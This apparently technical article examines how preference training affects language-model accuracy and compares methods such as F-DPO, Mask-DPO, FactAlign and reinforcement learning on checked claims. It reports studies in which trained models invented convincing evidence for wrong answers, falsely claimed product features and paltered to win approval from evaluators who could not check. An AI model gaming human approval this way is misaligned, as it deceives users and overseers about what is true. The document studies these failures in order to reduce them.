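| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the second row, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers by coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

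The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, sometimes defending one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first one.

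Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

A more serious objection is that nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The experiment shows what happens when people cannot check everything, as is probably the case for many Arena votes but less so for trained labelers with a short source text. Giving labelers more time doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because the reward model built from unhurried judgments led to about the same increase in accepted errors. But a reward model copies its labelers imperfectly, and the evaluators still had only three minutes. With more time, they might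 have caught the errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is the strongest evidence that the problem came from the human-based rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The catch rate can also change during training. In the second row of the table, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. With the invented points from the guessing example, a model would gain points on average at the 59% catch rate by making any claim more than 58% likely to be true. At 35%, that threshold would fall to 28%. A developer who measured the catch rate only before training would therefore underestimate the incentive to guess.

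### Misleading a buyer who cannot check

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the passage contained the evidence, but the evaluators had to find it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which the person giving feedback had no way to check. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth.

The researchers tested an AI shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B before and after training it to increase users' immediate satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or didn't mention the feature. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

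| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row closely matches the guessing example. The assistant had no information either way, but users liked positive claims and couldn't tell if they were false. To test whether training had confused the model about the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it separate multiple-choice questions about the features. After training, the assistant's claims matched these answers much less closely. The researchers conclude that the model could still represent what it had read about the product but no longer reported it reliably.

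The study also looked at paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. For example, an assistant may say that a fund has historically had strong returns but leave out its high risks. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased by 57.8% after training, and claims without evidence increased by 55.6%. Meanwhile, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating.

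Paltering also became more harmful after training. The researchers measured how well users' purchases served them and estimated the effect of each kind of misleading language while holding the others constant. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their scale before training and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with claims without evidence hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

Checking claims one at a time won't catch paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. If training penalizes only false claims, paltering may therefore become an easier way for a model to get a high rating.

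The figures for paltering are less certain than those for the feature claims. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, decided which responses contained it. In two studies of how people judge these kinds of language, people agreed little with each other (alpha was only 0.03 to 0.18), although the model matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. Paltering also increased much less outside the shopping scenarios, by 7.9% in tests with 100 different assistant roles and by 4.1% on political questions. The shopping experiment is an extreme case, since users rated responses with almost no way to catch a false claim.

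### When preference training improves accuracy

Preference training can also make responses more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues evaluated summaries on four 7-point scales, and their preference-trained models scored higher on all four, including accuracy, than models that had only imitated human-written summaries. Coverage improved most. The larger preference-trained model earned the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the imitation-only model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

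Labelers from the same project gave these ratings, so the summaries could in principle contain errors that they all missed, despite the improved ratings. That seems less likely than in the reading experiment, because these trained labelers could compare each summary with the original post. Stiennon and colleagues described the models' invented facts as fairly easy to spot. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of false content, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

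These results probably differ from the bad ones mainly in whether the people giving feedback could find the errors. Knowing the subject helps them only if they also have access to the evidence. People can quickly check a summary of under 48 tokens when its source is attached. Checking an argument about a long passage takes more than three minutes, and a shopper who sees only a price can't check a product's features at all.

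An error's effect on the label also depends on whether it displaces true content. In a very short summary, an invented detail takes space from a real one, so it tends to reduce coverage as well as accuracy. A long chat response can add doubtful details without removing anything. Labelers who like length or confidence, such as those who overlooked most errors in Hosking and colleagues' assertive responses, would then have to catch more of the errors to still prefer the accurate response.

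More training towards high scores also gives the model more opportunity to exploit any kind of error the reward model has learned not to penalize. The drift penalty limits this. New labels on newer models' responses do too, unless those models' errors are also harder for labelers to see.

Developers can find out which outcome a training run is producing by having adjudicators check samples of responses from before and after training, then measuring what share of the confirmed errors ordinary labelers caught in each sample. The second sample has to come from the trained model because its errors may be harder to see than those in older responses. If approval has risen and the share of errors caught has fallen, approval is weak evidence of accuracy, and the developers would have to rely on the adjudicators' error counts.

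## Training with separate labels for truth

Even if adjudicators find every false statement in a pair of responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) can't use those findings, because its updates apply to whole texts. Researchers have tried fixes ranging from ranking the responses by accuracy to labeling each sentence.

### Which sentences get the credit

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a labeler compares two responses of three sentences each.

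| Response | Sentence | True? | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | She was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Yes | Up |
| Preferred | She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. | Yes | Up |
| Preferred | She died in 1944. | No, in 1934 | Up |
| Rejected | She and her husband discovered radium. | Yes | Down |
| Rejected | She was born in Paris. | No | Down |
| Rejected | She won three Nobel Prizes. | No, two | Down |

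The labeler chose the more accurate response, yet DPO pushes two of the six sentences the wrong way. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, show why. The DPO loss depends on how much more likely a response has become since the start of training. A model writes each sentence $s_i$ after the prompt $x$ and the sentences before it, $s_{<i}$, so the log of this ratio is a sum over sentences:

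$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i} \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Every sentence in the preferred response enters the sum in the same way. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if training made the wrong death date ten times as likely and changed nothing else, the loss on this pair would fall from 0.69 to 0.58. Making the sentence about Warsaw ten times as likely instead would lower it by the same amount.

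Other pairs can reverse some of this effect. If the wrong date appears more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones, training should make it rarer overall. But if a false detail appears in only one pair, no other pair can correct it.

### Ranking by the share of true claims

One approach leaves DPO unchanged and replaces the labelers' preferences with a ranking by factual precision. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Meta's early open model Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims, and a smaller model judged whether Wikipedia supported each one. Of any two biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this method could produce up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.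 The researchers did the same with answers to 900 medical questions.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-Chat is the version Meta had trained on human preferences.

| Model | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims | Medical: true claims | Medical: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| After training on precision | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
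| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

The precision-trained model made fewer false claims without making fewer true ones. People also checked responses from its counterpart based on Llama-1 against Wikipedia. They found that training raised the accuracy of its biographies from 58% to 85%, close to the gain that the automated checker measured. For medical answers, they found a rise from 66% to 84%, so the checker's estimate of a rise from 53% to 81% overstated the gain.

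The trained models also wrote more plainly. GPT-4 judged the Llama-1 version less conversational than the model before preference training in 31 of 40 cases. The facts in one biography were accurate but not in a natural chronological order, a flaw that ranking by precision can't penalize.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured how such training affects helpfulness. They started from Llama-2 70B and built two sets of response pairs. For the first set, the model itself judged which response followed the instruction better. For the second, they used only instructions that called for facts and ranked the responses by the share of correct facts. They discarded a factual pair if its two responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model to the standard DPO model on 805 general instructions.

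| Training | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Wins against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard DPO, instruction pairs only | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both sets | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

Standard DPO made the model more helpful but added eight false facts to the average biography. Training on both sets kept the helpfulness and undid much of the harm to accuracy. Biographies still contained more false facts than before DPO, while answers to two other collections of factual questions contained slightly fewer.

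Shorter responses can be an improvement here, because a model that has little accurate information about someone should produce less text about them. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known person, the standard DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors. The full version of the method, which also changed the fine-tuning before DPO, gave a relatively short answer.

Lin and colleagues also found that training a model to prefer more accurate responses can make it less accurate. In a pilot study with the 7B version, they let a model look up documents before writing biographies, which raised factual precision from 39% to 55%. They then trained a model to prefer these biographies to ones written without documents, and the number of false facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. The likely reason is that the preferred biographies contained facts the model had never learned,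 so training taught it to make claims it had no basis for. Gu and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when only the preferred responses came from prompts with a reference document, but they suspected that the mismatch between the prompts caused it. Either way, it seems safer to rank a model's own responses than to have labelers improve one by adding facts.

#### When there is no source to check

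For subjects without a reference text as convenient as Wikipedia, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, asked a model the question 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Training Llama-1 with these scores cut its average number of false claims per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, but true claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6.

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper version of Tian and colleagues' method. They estimated that running the original method on LongFact, a set of questions that require long factual answers, would take 2 million calls to GPT-3.5. Instead, they sampled 30 responses per question and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A sentence earned 1 point if its group had at least two members and lost 1 point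 otherwise. They labeled the response with the highest total as preferred and the one with the lowest total as rejected.

On LongFact, factual precision rose from 79.8% to 82.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 78.0% to 84.6% for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. But Phi-3's responses shrank from 90 claims to 71. Because its samples had less in common, many of its sentences lost a point, so shorter responses tended to score higher.

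Checking whether samples agree can reveal details that a model invents differently each time, but not a mistake it repeats every time, because the sentence containing that mistake gets a point in every response. Training on these pairs would make the mistake more likely.

### Correcting the pair

A developer may want to follow human preferences except when they favor a false response over a factual one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labeler who prefers a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the plain answer "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a falsehood. If the preferred response has a 1 and the rejected response has a 0, F-DPO swaps them.

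It also adds a margin for pairs in which only the rejected response is false. If $m$ is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the rejected response is false and 0 in every other pair, where the loss is the same as in standard DPO. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, standard DPO starts with half its maximum push on a pair, and the push falls to 12% of the maximum once $m$ reaches 20. With the margin, the push is near its maximum at both points, so the model keeps learning from a factual difference long after the push from standard DPO would have become small.

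Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label responses from an existing preference dataset. They also had a language model write false versions of correct responses, with two or three errors each. The final set had 45,000 pairs, and in 10,000 of them both responses were labeled false. The table shows what the researchers call the hallucination rate, the share of each trained model's responses that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

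| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate for five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than standard DPO for all seven, but Gemma-2-2B's rate was still higher than before training. The margin usually lowered the rate more than the swaps did. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%.

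These figures need some caution because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and scored the trained models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human judgments on a sample, which is good but doesn't rule out shared blind spots. It also had different instructions for the two tasks. When labeling, it had to mark a response false for any vague, unverifiable or missing information, but when scoring, it was told not to be a harsh critic. The factuality scores also measured more than truth, since a model that refused to help break into an agency's encrypted communications got 9 and one that went along with the request got 1.

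The large improvement didn't carry over to AlpacaEval, the 805 general instructions that Lin and colleagues also used. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate there rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO, a difference of about ten responses that may be due to chance. The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a fixed-answer test on common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

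A more basic limit is that one yes-or-no label can't describe a mixed response. Both responses about Marie Curie contain an error, so both would get a 1. F-DPO would then treat the pair exactly as standard DPO does, making the wrong death date more likely. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the label doesn't capture partly correct answers, missing caveats, or true but misleading statements.

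They also tried removing the pairs in which both responses were false. Of the five models they tested this way, three had higher hallucination rates than with the full set and two had lower ones, so it isn't clear whether such pairs help. These pairs could make up most of the data when the checker is strict and the responses are long.

### One label per sentence

In 2023, Wu and colleagues developed fine-grained feedback, which gave each sentence its own reward for factuality but relied on reinforcement learning. Later methods use sentence labels in simpler kinds of training.

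#### Pushing every false sentence down

Huang and Chen based FactAlign on KTO, a training method that needs only a label of good or bad for each response, not a pair of responses. This made it easy to extend to sentences. FactAlign treats each sentence as a small response to the prompt and the text before it. A sentence is labeled good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. Training raises the probability of good sentences and lowers that of bad ones, whichever response they appear in. The sentence with the wrong death date would become less likely and the one about radium more likely, so this part of FactAlign changes the probability of all six sentences in the right direction.

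The full loss adds a label for the whole response:

$$L = L_{\text{response}} + 2\,L_{\text{sentences}}$$

In FactAlign, a response counts as good if its F1@100, which combines precision with a target of 100 claims, is above 0.75. A response with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.67 and counts as bad. Because false claims also count towards the target, a response with 100 claims, 39 of them false, scores 0.76 and counts as good. Training on the sentence labels discourages those 39 claims, while training on the response label encourages the text that contains them.

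Training increased the number of true claims for both Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but reduced the number of false claims only for Llama-3-8B. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The average number of claims per response doubled, from 67 to 135. These averages imply that true claims increased from about 52 to 108 and false ones from about 15 to 28. For Llama-3-8B, false claims fell from about 34 to 29.

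The sentence labels helped. In a single round of training, removing them lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Removing the general preference data did more harm, because the model often repeated itself. When Chen and colleagues reran FactAlign on Llama-3-8B with their own evaluation, precision on biographies rose by only 1.2 points, compared with 7.9 in the original paper. The gain evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

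#### Masking the wrong sentences

Mask-DPO keeps the pairs but leaves out the sentences that DPO would push the wrong way. If $a_i$ is 0 for a correct sentence and 1 for a false one, the two sums are

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j=1} \log \frac{\pi(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

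where $M_w$ covers the preferred response and $M_l$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)$$

In the example, $M_w$ contains the sentences about Warsaw and the two Nobel Prizes, and $M_l$ contains the ones about Paris and three prizes. Neither sum includes the wrong death date or the discovery of radium. Making the wrong date ten times as likely now leaves the loss at 0.69, so training doesn't favor that change. But unlike FactAlign, Mask-DPO doesn't train the model to make the wrong date less likely either.

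The mask applies to whole sentences, so it can't separate true and false claims within one. If the preferred response had said "She was born in Warsaw and died in 1944", the mask would drop both claims. If a rejected response had said it, training would make both claims less likely. A masked sentence also remains in the context for later sentences, so the model can still learn to continue from a false statement.

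Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot false sentences, to label Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 8,046 questions. For each question, they paired the response that had the highest share of correct sentences with the one that had the lowest. They then scored the trained model on 177 new questions, once with ANAH-v2 and once with FActScore, which they had not used to make the training labels.

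| Training | Correct, according to ANAH-v2 | Correct, according to FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on the same pairs | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The methods rank in the same order on both checkers, but the size of the improvement differs. Masking added 9 points on ANAH-v2 and only 2 on FActScore. Part of the difference comes from the units, since ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts smaller claims checked against Wikipedia. But the model also trained on ANAH-v2's labels and probably learned some of its biases. FActScore is the better guide because it is independent of those labels, and by that score most of the gain came from ranking by accuracy and less from the mask.

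On biographies, which weren't in the training data, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model, reached almost the same precision (38.0%), with 15.9 true facts and 24.0 false ones per biography. A reader might reasonably prefer either result.

An alternative to training is to have the untrained model write several answers and use a checker to choose the best. With 16 answers to each question and ANAH-v2 as the checker, 73.4% of the sentences in the chosen answers were correct, compared with 70.7% for a single answer from the trained model with the same sampling. However, this method requires running the checker for every question, and ANAH-v2 both chose and scored the answers.

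When training, it helps to spread the labels over many topics. With a third of the data, training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% correct sentences, while training on three questions for each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

#### How much a checker's mistakes matter

Sentence labels don't need to be perfect to improve on DPO. Suppose the preferred response has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected response has five of each. DPO pushes 7 of the 20 sentences the wrong way, or 35%. Suppose also that a checker catches 75% of the false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Mask-DPO would then push about 12 sentences, and on average only one of them the wrong way:

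$$\frac{2 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0.10}{8 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0.75 + 5 \times 0.10} = \frac{1.0}{11.95} \approx 8\%$$

This assumes the mistakes are random. If the checker relies on Wikipedia, it will tend to flag true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover, and training would steadily discourage those claims. Training also wouldn't correct errors that the checker regularly misses, just as it doesn't correct errors that labelers all miss.

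Human labels could avoid some of these problems, but they cost far more. The earlier estimate for one labeler per claim was about $28 per response, so checking two responses to each of Gu and colleagues' 8,046 questions would cost roughly $450,000. With a limited budget, it would be better to have people check, for each subject, a sample of the sentences the automated checker passed and a sample of those it flagged.

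### Rewarding checked claims

The methods so far mostly learn from responses collected before a round of training, so they can't respond to new kinds of error that appear during it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta instead checked each new response as Llama-3.1-8B wrote it, and used reinforcement learning to favor those with a higher reward. If a response has $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, the reward is

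$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference response}]$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and FactGRPO, the 2026 method described earlier, uses it alone. The second term rewards detail. The third is a bonus for a response that an AI judge finds better overall than the original model's. A response that breaks the required format gets −1.

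The researchers added the last two terms because, without them, a model can raise its precision by giving a short answer or changing the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. A win rate below 50% means that a GPT-4o judge preferred the original model's responses.

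| Reward | Precision | True claims | False or unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

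The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision and made more true claims than the original model, but its responses won only 36.9% of comparisons because it padded them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at claim labels would have chosen one of the least useful models in the table. For their main model, the researchers dropped the detail term ($\lambda = 0$) and set $\mu$ to 0.1.

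That small bonus was enough to change the outcome. A response with nine true claims out of ten scores 0.82 on the first term, and one with eight scores 0.73. The 0.1 bonus makes up for about one false claim in ten, so when two responses are nearly equal in precision, the more helpful one scores higher.

DPO on ranked pairs reached almost the same precision in this study, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. This was despite the two responses in each pair being matched in length to within 10%, which was done because the model otherwise learned to write much shorter answers. The comparison favors reinforcement learning, but the difference may come partly from the reward, since the DPO pairs were ranked without a term for overall quality.

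Reinforcement learning on checked claims still doesn't credit true and false claims separately within a response. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Everything in an above-average response is reinforced equally. If one response is 80% true and the average is 60%, its false claims become more likely along with its true ones. Fresh samples should reduce this problem over time, because responses with more false claims tend to fall below the average, but the sentence labels in Mask-DPO address the problem directly.

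The method also takes a lot of computing. The original checker needed about two minutes per response. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end graphics processors, in addition to the 40 they used for training. They considered human checking too expensive, so no person has confirmed the gain in precision. The model might have merely learned to satisfy its checker, so they scored the results with the original checker, which uses different models. But both checkers follow the same general procedure and could make the same mistakes.

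### Errors that no claim label records

All these methods can reward a response that misleads with true statements, such as the earlier answer that calling an ambulance in Japan is free, which omits that the hospital may charge. If that answer is the preferred response, Mask-DPO and FactAlign both raise the probability of its one true sentence, and a reward for precision gives it the highest score.

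Adding a judgment of overall quality helps only if the judge notices what a response leaves out. Developers could instead train on a separate label for misleading content, for example by never preferring a misleading response to one that is accurate and complete. None of the experiments above tested such a label, and developers would need a way to resolve disagreements about which responses are misleading.

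The experiments also used fairly small or old open models, none larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 2023. Larger models make fewer simple factual errors, so these methods have less to correct, and the remaining errors are harder for a checker to catch.

Developers can combine several of the options below. For example, they could label factual claims sentence by sentence and use ordinary preference labels for pairs of responses with similar accuracy.

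| Option | Labels needed | Cost | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs by factual precision | A verdict on every claim in several responses per prompt | Moderate with an automated checker, very high with people | Preferences for the less accurate response | Credit for false sentences in the preferred response, and lower helpfulness unless ordinary pairs stay in the data |
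| Rank pairs by agreement between samples | None | About 30 responses per prompt and a small model to group sentences | Details that the model invents differently each time | Mistakes that the model repeats, and sometimes shorter responses |
| Swap pairs and add a margin (F-DPO) | One yes-or-no label per response | Low | Pairs in which a false response beat a factual one | Pairs in which both responses contain errors |
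| Label sentences as good or bad (FactAlign) | A verdict on every claim, combined by sentence | Moderate | Credit and blame for each sentence | More false claims in total if the target rewards length |
| Mask sentences in each pair (Mask-DPO) | One yes-or-no label per sentence | Moderate | Credit for false sentences and blame for true ones | Sentences that are partly true, and fewer true facts per response |
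| Reinforcement learning on checked claims | A verdict on every claim in each new response, and a judgment of overall quality | High | Errors that appear during training, and padding if the quality term has enough weight | Credit for false claims in above-average responses, and the checker's own mistakes |
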